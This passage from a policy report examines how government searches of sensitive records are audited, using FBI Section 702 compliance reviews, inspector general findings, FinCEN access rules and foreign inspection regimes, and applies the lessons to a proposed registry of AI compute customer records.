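The method also fails if the agency and the provider agree to leave out the same searches. Hicks and colleagues assume that they don't. Frankle and colleagues fall back on a judge, who should check the ledger when prosecutors present the data as evidence. Many searches of compute records would never lead to a trial, so that check would often come too late or not at all. Providers do have some reason to refuse such an agreement, because they could be sued.

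### False reasons and missing entries

None of these methods can prove that a written reason is true. If Alvarez invents a filing to justify a search for Halvern, the log preserves the false reason and every proof still passes. The zero-knowledge proofs for court orders have the same limit, since they show that a demand matches an order but not that the agent told the judge the truth. A log entry can include a hash of the filing it cites, so that a filing written or altered afterwards won't match. Someone still has to read the filing and decide whether it justified the search.

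The methods also can't record a search that bypasses the log. The FBI's old participants filter created no query entries, so a Merkle tree would have had no record of those searches to protect. An analyst who searches an exported spreadsheet leaves no entry either. Frankle and colleagues acknowledge that technology alone can't ensure a log matches real events. When the provider isn't involved, an agency has to find these gaps by examining its software and watching how people use it.

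## Compliance audits and what a compliance rate means

In a compliance audit, reviewers take searches that officials have already run and read the filing behind each one to decide whether it justified the search under the rules. The compliance rate is the share of searches that pass. Supporters of Section 702 cite the FBI's recent rates of close to 99 percent as evidence that the bureau's internal safeguards work. The strength of that evidence depends on which searches the reviewers saw and who decided what counted as a violation.

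### How reviewers check a search

Suppose a reviewer draws Alvarez's search for Halvern from the log. The reviewer first opens the case file and checks whether the facts in the written reason are true. The reviewer then compares the search with the approval form and might find that the lawyer approved one month of usage but Alvarez retrieved a year.

Alvarez replies that it was an oversight. The reviewer classifies the search as broader than approved and reports it to the body that oversees the agency. The agency deletes the other eleven months of records, including any copy at the Treasury. If the error looks careless or deliberate, a disciplinary office takes over. Checking the case file is the step a busy reviewer is most tempted to skip, but without it the audit only tests how well Alvarez writes a justification.

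Two offices check the FBI's searches of Section 702 data: the Justice Department's National Security Division and the FBI's own Office of Internal Auditing, which dates from 2020. Both get logs from the FBI's search systems every week. According to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General, the FBI's auditors check:

- whether someone with the right authority approved the search
- whether the search terms and limits match the approval
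- whether the purpose, the facts and the scope meet the query standard
- whether the user correctly labeled the term as an American's
- whether the user sorted, filtered or searched within the results
- whether the user filed the approval form

If something is missing, an auditor emails the user and copies a lawyer. The division's lawyers then judge each query for themselves, but they check the FBI auditors' worksheet before contacting a user so that the user doesn't have to answer the same question twice. They must report every violation they find to the FISC, and the department includes the violations in its twice-yearly reports to Congress.

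Before RISAA, the division reviewed samples that generally covered 90 days of searches at a subset of field offices. It visited some of the smaller offices only once every four years, according to Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board staff. RISAA required it to review every U.S. person query within 180 days, but only until April 20, 2026 at the latest. The inspector general recommended that the division continue after that date, and the FBI replied that it would keep working with the division to review all U.S. person queries.

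Even a review of every query has gaps. The division has no direct access to the FBI's systems and depends on the logs that the FBI sends. It also reviews all the queries that users labeled as concerning Americans, but only a sample of the rest. In one set of reviews, covering 18 field offices and one headquarters division, it examined 10,667 queries labeled as non-U.S. person and found 149 violations. In 64 of these, the label was wrong because the search term belonged to an American.

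The board's staff emphasize that at least three people now review each U.S. person query: the approver, an FBI auditor and a Justice Department lawyer. How much the extra reviews add depends on how independent they are. If two auditors each miss one violation in five and work separately, they will both miss one in 25. If one relies on the other's notes, they could both miss nearly one in five.

The FBI's audit office would struggle to do these audits alone. At the time of the inspector general's review, its national security unit had three full-time employees and three contract auditors, with more than a dozen positions vacant. In 2025 the FBI moved the office into its Inspection Division and eliminated the assistant director post that had led it. National Security Division witnesses said the office lacked the expertise to decide by itself which violations to report to the court.

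### Penalties for improper searches

The FBI introduced escalating penalties in June 2023 and extended them to approvers in July 2024. They depend on how many negligent violations an employee has had in the past 24 months:

| Finding | Consequence |
|---|---|
| First negligent violation | The employee loses access to FISA data until completing the training again and getting individual instruction from an FBI lawyer |
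| Second | The employee must also attend a Justice Department review, and a lawyer must approve all of the employee's searches for two weeks to a year |
| Third | The employee loses access while an assistant director reviews the employee's record, and may then lose it permanently or face a misconduct referral |
| Suspected recklessness or intent | The employee loses access immediately and the Inspection Division investigates, with penalties under the FBI's disciplinary code that can go as far as dismissal |

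Few employees have reached even the first step. Between June 2023 and November 2024, the FBI decided more than 800 cases and found negligence in six. Five employees had not considered the query standard, for example by running searches that FBI training described as unlikely to meet it. The sixth had labeled an American as a foreigner to see the results without writing a reason. All six lost access until they had retrained, and none had a second negligent violation. The FBI referred one other employee to the Inspection Division to find out whether that person had deliberately avoided getting approval for searches on members of news organizations.

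The FBI found negligence in fewer than 1 percent of cases. Nearly all the errors may have been honest, and many were typing mistakes, but the FBI may also be lenient with its own staff. It classed some searches as non-negligent even though the user had too few facts linking the person to a foreign power, which is the kind of error the query standard is meant to prevent. According to the board's staff, every improper search in this period was related to an FBI investigation. That is reassuring about personal snooping, but it covers only searches that reviewers saw and recognized as improper.

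Official accounts differ on how strict the first response to a violation is. A government fact sheet, *Section 702 by the Numbers* (2026), states that anyone involved in a violation immediately loses access to raw FISA data pending review. The inspector general found that suspension is not automatic and that the FBI sometimes waives it when a finding of negligence is unlikely. The inspector general's account is probably more accurate because it rests on interviews with people who run the process.

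### What the published rates count

The published figures for FBI searches differ in what they cover:

| Searches reviewed | Period | Number reviewed | Compliance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample of all FISA queries, by the FBI's auditors | April 2020 to March 2021 | 2,159 | 82%, query standard only |
| Sample of all FISA queries, by the FBI's auditors | July 2021 to March 2022 | 558 | 96%, query standard only |
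| All labeled U.S. person queries, by the Justice Department | April 20, 2024 to April 20, 2025 | 9,089 | 98.6%, all rules; 99.3%, query standard only |
| Queries labeled non-U.S. person, from 18 field offices and one headquarters division, by the Justice Department | 60- to 90-day periods, April 2024 to January 2025 | 10,667 | 98.6%, all rules |
| U.S. person queries in the fact sheet of March 25, 2026 | Not stated | Not stated | 98.9% |

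The 98.6 percent in the inspector general's report of October 2025 comes from 127 violations among 9,089 queries. The violations vary greatly in seriousness:

| Type of error | Queries |
|---|---|
| No lawyer's approval | 49 |
| Typing error in the search term | 37 |
| Too few facts to justify the search | 18 |
| Search broader than approved | 13 |
| Search on a news organization or its staff without the Deputy Director's approval | 7 |
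| Written reason too thin | 3 |

For someone worried about baseless searches, the important number is the 18, about 0.2 percent of the total. The seven searches on the media had proper grounds, but a safeguard failed twice. The user marked them as media searches on the approval form, but the lawyer who approved it did not mention that the Deputy Director also had to approve them, and the user then ran them without marking them as sensitive. In a single compliance rate, these searches count the same as seven mistyped phone numbers.

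The 98.9 percent figure is harder to interpret because the fact sheet doesn't give the period covered, the number of queries or the types of error. The figure may not reflect any improvement in judgment, because the earlier rate would also have been 98.9 percent without the 23 missing approvals from RISAA's first two months.

Comparisons with years before RISAA are weaker still, because those rates came from samples of field offices. From December 2023 through May 2024, the FBI's error rate in such a sample was 5.29 percent. Without one analyst who had misunderstood the rules, it would have been 1.61 percent. A sample of different offices could have excluded that analyst and produced a much lower error rate. Still, the fall in violations since 2021 is too large to be explained by sampling, because improper batch queries have almost disappeared.

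### The objection that the government grades itself

According to *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026), the FBI's compliance rate has become part of the debate over restoring Section 702, which some lawmakers hope to do through the annual defense bill. The American Prospect (2026) objects that the evidence for better compliance comes from the FBI, the Justice Department and the Director of National Intelligence. The inspector general relied on the National Security Division's judgments about which searches broke the rules and did not separately check individual searches.

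Outsiders can't easily repeat these audits because the records are hard to get. In March 2026 James Boasberg, chief judge of the federal district court in Washington, ordered the Justice Department to disclose records of FISA violations. The department was still withholding records four weeks later, according to *Trump DOJ Continues To Withhold FISA Section 702 Noncompliance Records* (Eddington, 2026). The Cato Institute (2026), which sued for such records in a separate case, reported in June that the FBI planned to make its first monthly release, of 128 pages, in August.

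The National Security Division's history is the best evidence that self-assessment can be useful. Its reviewers found most of the violations that embarrassed the FBI between 2018 and 2022, and they also discovered the participants filter. They work in a different part of the Justice Department from the agents they check, and they must report what they find to a court. They seem unlikely to have overlooked thousands of plainly baseless searches in the logs.

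The critics have a stronger case about searches that never reached the reviewers. Goitein (2026) told Congress that the falling violation rate came with an "enormous caveat" because the FBI did not track or audit searches run through the filter. The Brennan Center adds that abuses through similar tools are probably going undetected. Just Security concludes that courts should approve searches instead, and argues that this would also relieve agents, since the only penalty for a weak application would be a refusal. A court would still need auditors to find agents who searched without applying.

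### How missing searches change the rate

A small number of missing searches can matter a great deal. In this invented example, a system logs 10,000 searches in a year, and another 2,000 bypass the log:

| | Searches | Violations | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logged | 10,000 | 100 | 1% |
| Unlogged | 2,000 | 400 | 20% |
| All | 12,000 | 500 | 4.2% |

The auditors could review all 10,000 logged searches without error and correctly report 99 percent compliance. The true rate, counting unlogged searches, would be 95.8 percent, and the auditors would have seen only a fifth of the violations.

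The result depends on violations being more common among unlogged searches than logged ones. If only 1 percent of the unlogged searches were violations too, the overall rate would stay at 1 percent. A higher rate is to be expected, because people who know they are breaking the rules will look for a way to search without being logged, and software that doesn't recognize a search won't prompt the user for the reason or approval that the rules require.

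The second reason applies to the FBI's filter, which ran for about ten of the twelve months covered by the 98.6 percent figure. Suppose agents used it for 1,000 searches about Americans in that time. This number is also invented, since nobody has the real one. If none of those searches had the required approval, violations would rise from 127 to 1,127 out of 10,089, and compliance with all the rules would fall to about 89 percent. The rate for the query standard alone might hardly change if, as the National Security Division thought, most of the filter searches met it. The filter therefore casts more doubt on whether FBI staff followed RISAA's procedures than on whether they had good grounds for their searches.

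### What a random sample can find

An agency with too many searches to review has to choose some of them. If a share p of all searches are violations and a reviewer draws n searches at random, the chance of finding at least one violation is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Here 1 − p is the chance that a single search is clean, and (1 − p)ⁿ is the chance that all n are. The formula assumes that the log is much larger than the sample and that the reviewer recognizes every violation. It gives these results:

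| True violation rate | 300 searches sampled | 3,000 sampled | 30,000 sampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 95% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 26% | 95% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3% | 26% | 95% |

A sample of 300 searches is good for detecting a widespread misunderstanding, such as the FBI's loose reading of its query standard before 2022. If the reviewer finds no violations in the sample, the true violation rate is probably below 1 percent. But the reviewer would almost certainly miss one employee who looks up an ex-partner twice a year.

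Deliberate abuse is also harder to recognize. An employee who mistypes a number has no reason to hide it, while one who is helping a friend's company will write a plausible reason for the search. If reviewers recognize only one false reason in ten, a violation rate of 1 in 100 is as hard to detect as one of 1 in 1,000, and the chance of finding at least one violation in a sample of 300 searches drops from 95 to 26 percent. Reviewing every search, as the Justice Department does for the FBI, ensures that no violation is missed because it wasn't sampled, but reviewers can still believe a false reason.

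Risk-based selection is more likely to catch improper searches because it concentrates on those that look unusual. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a registry logs 10,000 searches a year and an analyst runs three of them for a friend. A random sample of 300 has about a 9 percent chance of including at least one of the three. Suppose software instead picks 300 searches with warning signs, such as a closed case, a late hour or a company outside the analyst's usual work. If each of the three has an even chance of being picked, the chance of including at least one rises to about 88 percent.

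An agency needs a random sample of searches to estimate how common violations are, and a risk-based selection to catch the people who commit them. The violation rate among searches flagged as risky will be much higher than in the log as a whole, so the agency can't publish it as the general rate. It should also keep some of the warning signs secret from staff, who could otherwise avoid triggering them.

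### Suspicious patterns in Minnesota's driver records

The Minnesota Office of the Legislative Auditor used this approach in a February 2013 study, *Law Enforcement's Use of State Databases*. Police across the state could look up drivers' addresses, photographs and records on a state website. The auditors analyzed each user's searches over a year instead of reading the reason for each search. They looked for patterns such as searches for people with the user's own last name, or searches heavily skewed toward one sex. They concluded that more than half of the law enforcement users may have made questionable searches in fiscal year 2012.

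Some of the flagged searches may be legitimate, so that finding is not a misuse rate. An officer named Johnson in Minnesota will stop many unrelated people with the same surname, and an officer who investigates domestic violence may have good reason to look up more women than men. Someone has to compare the flagged searches with case files and duty rosters before accusing anyone.

The sex ratio also needs a statistical test. In an invented example, 40 percent of the drivers whom a department's officers look up are women. An officer who runs 20 searches would look up 8 women on average, and 12 would be only slightly unusual. An officer who runs 400 would look up about 160, give or take 20. If that officer looked up 240, chance would be a very poor explanation. The method therefore works best on heavy users and can miss someone who misuses the system once.

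Two Minnesota cases from that period involved misuse that someone reviewing searches one at a time would probably have missed. In one, more than 100 officers had looked up Anne Rasmusson, a former police officer, a total of over 400 times. Each search looked routine, and the pattern appears only when someone groups the log by the person searched for. In the other, an employee of the state's Department of Natural Resources had looked up about 5,000 people, roughly 90 percent of them women. An auditor would have to group the log by user to find him.

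Auditors of compute customer records could look for similar patterns. An analyst whose searches focus on one company's competitors deserves a closer look. So does a burst of searches for a developer just after news reports about its next model, since officials may be searching out of curiosity.

### Searches of bank reports at FinCEN

The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury, runs a database that is more like a compute registry than Section 702 data is. Banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 and activity they find suspicious to FinCEN. The reports identify customers and describe their payments, and police and regulators can search them without a warrant. In 2023, more than 14,000 officials ran over 3 million searches, according to a December 2024 report by the House Judiciary Committee's Republican majority.

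Reviewing all 3 million of those searches at five minutes each would take 250,000 hours, or a year of full-time work for about 125 people. Reviewing the FBI's 9,089 queries at the same pace would take about 760 hours. FinCEN would have to rely on samples and warning signs. Even rare abuse matters at this scale, because if 1 search in 10,000 were improper, there would be about 300 improper searches a year. A random sample of 300 searches would have a 3 percent chance of including at least one of them.

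In January 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found more basic weaknesses in the systems that held these reports at FinCEN, the tax service and another Treasury unit. The agencies did not always limit users to the data they needed for their jobs or log what users did in the databases. In 2020 the office mainly studied how useful the reports were and what they cost banks, and it recommended that FinCEN do more to promote the reports' use among police agencies without direct access. Neither audit produced a compliance rate for searches like the FBI's.

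Access logs can help identify who leaked a record once investigators know what was leaked. In 2018, John Fry, an analyst in the IRS's criminal investigation branch, downloaded reports on the bank accounts of Michael Cohen, then President Trump's lawyer. He passed details to Michael Avenatti, a lawyer opposing Trump in a dispute, who published them. Investigators used the access records to trace the downloads to Fry, who pleaded guilty in 2019 and received five years' probation and a $5,000 fine. They could start from the leak, but a routine audit would not have had that lead. If Fry had only told a friend, a reviewer would have had to notice that he was opening reports unrelated to his cases.

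### The access rule for the company-ownership registry

Congress imposed much stricter audit duties on another FinCEN database. The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 required most small US companies to report their real owners, and FinCEN's access rule, section 1010.955 of its regulations, governs who may see the reports. Before an agency gets access, it must sign an agreement with FinCEN and adopt security procedures. Its duties then include:

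- keeping a permanent, auditable record of each request, with the date, the requester's name, the reason and any further disclosure
- recording enough information for someone to reconstruct the justification later
- auditing its own use every year and cooperating with FinCEN's annual audit
- having its head certify twice a year that its procedures comply with the rule

A federal official must also certify the specific reasons why the information is relevant to a national security, intelligence or law enforcement activity. State and local police need a court's authorization to seek it. Individuals who use or disclose the information without authorization can face a civil penalty of $500 a day. A criminal conviction can bring a fine of up to $250,000 and up to five years in prison. Both criminal maximums double if the offense accompanies another federal crime or is part of a large pattern of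 illegal activity. FinCEN can also cut off the access of an agency that breaks the rule, which gives the agency's leaders a reason to take the audits seriously.

This design corrects several weaknesses in the FBI's system. The reason for a search goes into a permanent record, the body that holds the data audits the agencies that search it, and an agency head has to sign for the result. Self-assessment remains a problem because FinCEN is part of the Treasury, which also uses the registry. The yearly audits also start from the agencies' own request records, so an auditor looking for missing requests would have to compare those records with FinCEN's log of disclosures.

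The access rule has had little testing in practice. It took effect in February 2024, and FinCEN first gave access to a small group of federal agencies. In March 2025 an interim rule exempted all companies formed in the United States, which were nearly all of the roughly 32 million companies FinCEN had expected to report. Only foreign companies registered to do business in a US state still have to file, and they don't have to name owners who are US persons. The access rule and its penalties remain in place, but the registry no longer receives most of the records Congress designed them to protect.

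## Inspectors general, courts and other outside reviewers

Suppose an internal auditor finds that an agency employee searched the customer records for a friend's competitor. The auditor reports this to the agency's managers, who may discipline the employee or may decide that a scandal would hurt the agency more than the search did. An outside reviewer reports to someone other than those managers, such as Congress or a judge. The reviewer can demand the employee's emails as well as the log entry, and can investigate questions that nobody at the agency has asked, such as why so many searches concern one company.

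Outside reviewers don't always have both job security and good access to the files. A president may be able to fire the reviewer with the best access, while a judge with a secure job may know only what the government chooses to report.

### Who appoints the reviewers and what they can order

Four kinds of outside reviewer have examined the FBI's Section 702 searches:

| Reviewer | Who appoints | Who can remove | What the reviewer sees | What the reviewer can order |
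|---|---|---|---|---|
| Justice Department inspector general | President, with Senate approval | President, after 30 days' notice to Congress with detailed reasons | Nearly all of the department's records | Nothing; makes recommendations |
| FISC | Chief Justice, who picks sitting federal judges for terms of up to seven years | Congress, by impeachment | What the government submits, plus arguments from outside experts | Changes to search rules, reports, limits on using data |
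| Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | President, with Senate approval | President, though two former members have challenged this in court | Agency records on counterterrorism programs | Nothing; makes recommendations |
| Congressional committees | Each chamber, on the parties' advice | The chamber | Classified reports, briefings and court opinions | Documents and testimony, by subpoena |

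The court has the most direct power over searches. In January 2025 it refused to let the government use a surveillance technique because the proposed use didn't meet the statute's requirements, according to an ODNI press release (2025). But *FISA Violations*, a summary of past incidents, notes that the court can't independently check compliance and relies on the government to report its own violations. Congress tried to reduce this dependence through RISAA, which requires outside experts, called amici curiae, to take part in every annual Section 702 proceeding. They can challenge the government's legal arguments, but they don't search the FBI's systems for violations.

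Reviewers can get rules changed even without the power to give orders. Congress wrote several recommendations from the oversight board's 2023 report into RISAA. Congress can also end a program or cut its funding, but these powers are too broad to use easily against a single bad practice.

A House bill of April 2026 would have added a monthly civil liberties review of the FBI's queries. A monthly review could catch a bad practice much sooner than a report every few years. On April 30, Congress passed only a 45-day extension of Section 702 to allow more negotiation, The Intercept (2026) reported. The proposal had not become law when Section 702 lapsed in June.

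### The NSA searches that the court learned about late

A 2016 case shows what can happen when the reviewer who finds a problem can't order a remedy. The NSA was collecting some Section 702 data "upstream", from the cables that carry internet traffic. This swept in messages that merely mentioned a target, including some between Americans, so rules in force since 2011 banned analysts from searching upstream data with Americans' names, numbers or email addresses.

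To test whether analysts obeyed the ban, the NSA's inspector general used a list of identifiers belonging to Americans whom the NSA was already targeting under other parts of FISA. Reviewers could then check the search records for known identifiers instead of guessing which of millions of terms belonged to Americans. They found that analysts had been breaking the rule. According to Lawfare's summary, the problem was widespread in every period under review. The number of analysts involved and the number of improper searches remain secret.

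The inspector general's report is dated January 7, 2016, but the government did not tell the FISC about the violations until October 24, two days before the court's deadline for deciding whether to renew the program. At a hearing on October 26, the court accused the NSA of an institutional "lack of candor" and called the matter a very serious Fourth Amendment issue.

The court extended its deadline twice while the government investigated. Its *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2017), issued that April, reports that the NSA later examined searches that used these identifiers in one tool between November 2015 and May 2016, and estimated that about 85 percent broke the rules. That rate can't be applied to all NSA searches, because the sample covered only one tool and Americans who were already surveillance targets, and many of the searches repeated the same identifier over different dates.

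The NSA later had to explain the delay of almost ten months to the Senate. Its lawyer Paul Morris told senators that the agency had at first identified some errors. *NSA's Unsatisfying Response to Rosemary Collyer's "Lack of Candor" Accusations*, on the commentary site emptywheel, criticizes this account. Even if the NSA was still working out the extent of the problem, it could have told the court in January what it knew.

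Once the court had the facts, its pressure had a large effect. In 2017 the NSA stopped collecting messages that only mentioned a target, which removed the main reason for the special ban. The government published the court's opinion that May, and the NSA released a redacted version of the inspector general's report the same day, according to ODNI's *Release of the FISC Opinion Approving the 2016 Section 702 Certifications*.

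At the time of the review, the NSA's inspector general was an appointee of the agency's director. Despite this weak formal independence, the inspector general uncovered a serious failure, apparently because the office could examine the search records and chose a good test. But the findings could stay inside the government for months. A law could prevent this by requiring an inspector general to send such findings to the court and the agency at the same time.

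### The Justice Department review of October 2025

RISAA required the Justice Department's inspector general to find out within 545 days how well the FBI was following its search rules, which reforms had helped, and whether the FBI's internal audit office was effective. Investigators interviewed 26 people, watched demonstrations of the search systems, and read court opinions, training materials, approval records and audits.

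The DOJ Office of the Inspector General found that the FBI had put all of RISAA's search reforms into effect and appeared to have stopped the widespread improper searches of earlier years. But its review covered only the first year after RISAA, and it declined to conclude that the FBI's problems were entirely in the past.

The inspector general relied on the National Security Division's decisions about which searches broke the rules. This was a reasonable way to study a whole system in limited time, but it means the review adds little independent evidence about the compliance rate. If the division's lawyers had accepted a false reason for a search, the inspector general would have counted that search as proper too.

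In 2020 the same office's auditors checked the statements in a sample of 29 FBI applications for individual FISA surveillance orders against the supporting documents. The FBI couldn't find the supporting files for four applications, and the auditors found apparent errors or unsupported statements in all of the other 25. The Justice Department later said that nearly all of the errors were minor, but the audit showed that the FBI was not reliably following its own procedure for checking facts. The 2025 review included no similar test of the reasons that agents typed for their searches.

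The review is more reliable on matters the investigators examined directly. They could see how the software worked, compare the approval rules with the law, and ask agents what slowed them down. Their finding that the FBI had installed the required controls is therefore better supported than their finding about how often agents misused the system.

In June the Senate Republican Leader's office (2026) circulated a newspaper editorial that cited the review as evidence for the broader claim that the reforms appeared to be working. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board staff had reached a similar conclusion in April, citing both the inspector general and the FISC. On compliance, the inspector general and the court both depended heavily on the National Security Division's findings, so agreement among the three reviewers is weaker evidence than three separate checks would be.

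The review also warned that later court decisions could change which past actions counted as violations. Five months after the review came out, the FISC ruled against the agencies' filter tools. Depending on the contents of that secret opinion, the violation count for the year under review may have to rise.

The FBI can ignore the inspector general's recommendations. One of the four was that the FBI record every request to the Deputy Director for a sensitive search, including those he refuses. The FBI declined to record the refusals, saying that this would take extra resources without protecting anyone's privacy. The inspector general answered that a spreadsheet would be enough and that the records would show whether the FBI applied its standards consistently. The inspector general has the better argument, since there seem to be few requests.

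Deputy Director Dan Bongino also declined a voluntary interview. The inspector general decided not to try to compel his testimony, mainly because Bongino had been deputy director for only about a month of the period under review.

### Removals since January 2025

On January 24, 2025, President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general. A 2022 law requires a president to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons for each removal, and he gave neither. Eight of them sued. In September 2025, Judge Ana Reyes of the federal district court in Washington ruled that the dismissals were unlawful but refused to reinstate the plaintiffs. She reasoned that the president could give the notice and dismiss them again a month later.

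That ruling leaves the notice requirement with little force. The requirement can delay a removal and embarrass a president who has no good reason for it, but it doesn't guarantee that an inspector general can finish an investigation. The Justice Department's inspector general, Michael Horowitz, was not among those dismissed, but he had left by the time the 2025 review came out, and the FBI addressed its response to an acting inspector general. An acting official who hopes for a permanent appointment has a reason to avoid angering the president, though such an official may still do careful work.

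The oversight board lost most of its members in the same month. By law it has five seats, and no more than three members can belong to the same party. Trump removed its three Democratic members: Sharon Bradford Franklin, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, a computer scientist who had helped design the 2014 protocol for checking secret searches. LeBlanc and Felten sued. A district judge ruled in May 2025 that their removal was unlawful, but an appeals court put that ruling on hold in July.

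The board needs three members for a quorum, but its April 2026 report lists only one, Beth Williams. According to a footnote, a board with a quorum approved the project in December 2024 but never voted on the report. The staff published it under a policy the board adopted in October 2024 for periods without a quorum, and gave a longer, classified version to Congress and the White House.

The staff's factual work can still be sound, and their report criticizes some FBI practices. But it lacks the argument among board members with different views. In 2023 the three Democrats formed a majority in favor of requiring the FISC's approval before agents read the results of most searches about Americans, while Williams and another Republican member disagreed. The 2026 report examines only how the program has changed since then. Without a voting board, readers can't tell whether a majority would still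 have wanted a judge's approval.

### The withheld opinion of March 2026

The FISC remained independent through these changes, and in March 2026 it criticized the agencies' filter tools. But its opinions are classified, and the public can read them only after the executive branch has reviewed them for release, so the agencies' superiors control when critics can see the court's findings.

The Justice Department delivered the opinion to Congress in April. Senator Ron Wyden wanted to make its release a condition of the short extension of Section 702. The American Prospect reported that Tom Cotton, the Republican chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, objected. Wyden settled for a letter from Cotton and Mark Warner, the committee's senior Democrat. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the letter went to Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, and Todd Blanche, then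 acting Attorney General.

*Wyden Secures Commitment to Release Classified Surveillance Opinion Before FISA 702 Debate*, from Sen. Ron Wyden's office, includes the text of a letter from Cotton and Warner. They wrote that a declassification review was already under way and that they expected the opinion to be published within 15 days. The letter had no legal force, and the opinion had not been released by May 15. In June, Wyden told colleagues that the administration had refused to comply.

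According to its public documentation, the administration reviews significant opinions for release within 180 days. This firmer deadline was September 13, and Baratta (2026) reported that month in *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* that it had passed. The Director of National Intelligence is responsible for meeting it. That office had changed hands twice since the senators' letter, with Bill Pulte becoming acting director in June and Jay Clayton holding the post by September.

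In October, Wyden and Senator Adam Schiff wrote to Clayton and Blanche, accusing the administration of breaking the law. They asked them to explain the delay and name the officials responsible by November 6, according to VPNLab's *Senators*. Jake Laperruque also argued in Just Security that month that the government was breaking the law to hide its misconduct (*Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, 2026).

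EPIC also sought the opinion through a Freedom of Information Act request on October 7, and Clayton's office agreed on October 15 to handle the request quickly. The office then did not answer two requests for an update, as Rijo (2026) reports in *US surveillance ruling 72 days overdue for release, privacy group EPIC sues*. On November 24, EPIC asked the federal district court in Washington to order the release. Its complaint says the office has neither made a decision nor asked for more time, so EPIC has no official explanation to dispute.

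Some of the delay may be legitimate, because reviewers have to remove details that would reveal intelligence methods, and an opinion about search software may contain many of them. But the same administration published the court's opinions of January and March 2025 within about six months, and both included rulings or findings unfavorable to the government. It could publish a redacted version of this opinion, or at least a summary of the legal ruling.

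The secrecy hampers the debate over whether Congress should restore Section 702, because members can read the opinion but most of the people trying to persuade them can't. According to Mother Jones' *Congress Is in Chaos Over a Surveillance Law* (2026), some reporters wrongly linked the opinion to Wyden's warning about a secret interpretation of the law, which concerns a different classified opinion.

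### Inspections in Britain and Australia

Other countries have inspectors who oversee government access to records that resemble compute customer records more closely than private messages do. In Britain, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a current or former senior judge, oversees official access to communications data, such as subscribers' identities and call records. The prime minister appoints the commissioner on the recommendation of senior judges and ministers, and in most cases can remove the commissioner only if both houses of Parliament agree. This makes the commissioner harder to remove than a US inspector general.

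The commissioner's inspectors visit authorities, examine their requests and interview staff. If an error has seriously harmed someone, the commissioner must tell that person if disclosure is in the public interest. Few similar systems give the subject of a mistaken search any chance to learn of it.

Figures from 2015, under an earlier commissioner, show the usual scale of errors. British authorities acquired about 760,000 items of data, and about 1,200 errors were reported, or roughly one for every 630 items. The commissioner classed 23 as serious. A wrong digit or time zone in a request about an internet address could send police to an innocent family's home. Since authorities and phone companies reported most of the errors themselves, the figures capture honest mistakes better than deliberate misuse.

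Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman inspects police access to communications data. In a 2021 report, it found that police in Canberra had requested the locations of mobile phones about 1,700 times between 2015 and early 2020. It could confirm full compliance with the law for only nine of those requests.

The British figure covers every kind of request across the country, while the Australian one covers a single kind of request by one force, so the two results don't show that British police were hundreds of times more careful. Many of the Canberra requests failed because officers had not followed the approval process or kept the right records, so the Ombudsman couldn't establish whether they had good reasons.

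The Ombudsman's regular inspections had missed the problem for years because officers had made the requests outside the central system that inspectors checked. The Australian Federal Police, which runs Canberra's police force, eventually disclosed them. Phone companies had answered the requests, so an inspector who had asked the companies for their own lists could have found the missing ones much earlier.

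### Who could review Commerce's searches

The Commerce Department already holds license applications and shipment reports that identify large users of AI chips. Its inspector general is the obvious reviewer for searches of those records and can demand the department's files without a court order. But the president can remove this inspector general as easily as the others, and the office covers only Commerce. If Alvarez sends Halvern's payment details to the Treasury, a different inspector general has to find out what happened to them there.

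Neither body that specializes in surveillance is well suited to review these queries. The oversight board's legal mandate covers efforts to prevent terrorism, which would exclude most searches about chip exports. The FISC has no role in how Commerce searches its own business records.

Export control law generally keeps license information confidential, but the Commerce Department must give it to a relevant congressional committee if the committee's chair or senior minority member asks. The minority's right to ask matters because a chair from the president's party may not want to embarrass the administration. A committee would still need staff with the time and skill to compare search logs with case files.

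The Government Accountability Office has such staff, and its head, the comptroller general, is the hardest of these officials to remove. The comptroller general serves a single 15-year term, and a president can't remove him or her without Congress. The office could draw its own sample of Commerce's searches and follow the records to the Treasury or the FBI. But it usually investigates when Congress asks, so a law would have to require regular reviews. It also can't order an agency to stop a search. If Congress wants a reviewer who can block improper searches of compute records, it will have to give that job to a court.

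## Transparency reports by cloud providers and governments

The public can't see the search records that inspectors general, judges and congressional committees can read, so it has to rely on transparency reports, in which a company or government publishes the number of demands or searches in a given period and their outcomes. Google began publishing such figures in 2010, and most large cloud providers now do so every six months.

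### How a demand becomes a number

Suppose a prosecutor wants the billing details of three accounts that belong to Halvern, the invented company from the earlier examples, and subpoenas its cloud provider, Microsoft. The *Government Requests for Customer Data Report* explains how Microsoft would handle this. The subpoena arrives through a secure portal for vetted agencies. Staff can reject it if it is unsigned, has the wrong dates, asks for too much or should have gone to another company. Because Halvern is a business, they also ask the prosecutor to get the records from Halvern itself. If that fails and the subpoena is valid, Microsoft sends the data through the same portal.

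In the next report, the subpoena would add one request, three accounts and one disclosure of non-content data. These terms are easy to misread:

- A request is one legal demand, whether it names one account or five hundred.
- An account is not a person. One customer can have several, so the number of accounts usually overstates the number of people or companies affected.
- "Non-content" data includes names, network addresses and billing information. Nearly everything in a compute customer record belongs here.
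- "Content" is what customers write or store. Microsoft requires a warrant or its local equivalent before disclosing it.
- A disclosure can be partial. Google's *Enterprise Cloud requests for customer information* gives the percentage of requests where the company disclosed "some information", so handing over Halvern's address but not its payment history would count.

Companies also sort demands differently. Cloudflare, which carries and protects web traffic, lists criminal subpoenas, administrative subpoenas, court orders and search warrants under separate headings in its *Transparency Report*, so readers can see how often a judge was involved. Anthropic combines subpoenas and court orders for non-content data in a single row.

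### Figures for business cloud customers

Microsoft's figures for July to December 2025 show how rarely police ask a cloud provider about a business:

| | Consumer accounts | Business, government and school customers |
|---|---|---|
| Requests worldwide | 27,412 | 190 |
| Content disclosed | 5% | 45 requests (24%) |
| Only non-content data disclosed | 61% | 49 requests (26%) |
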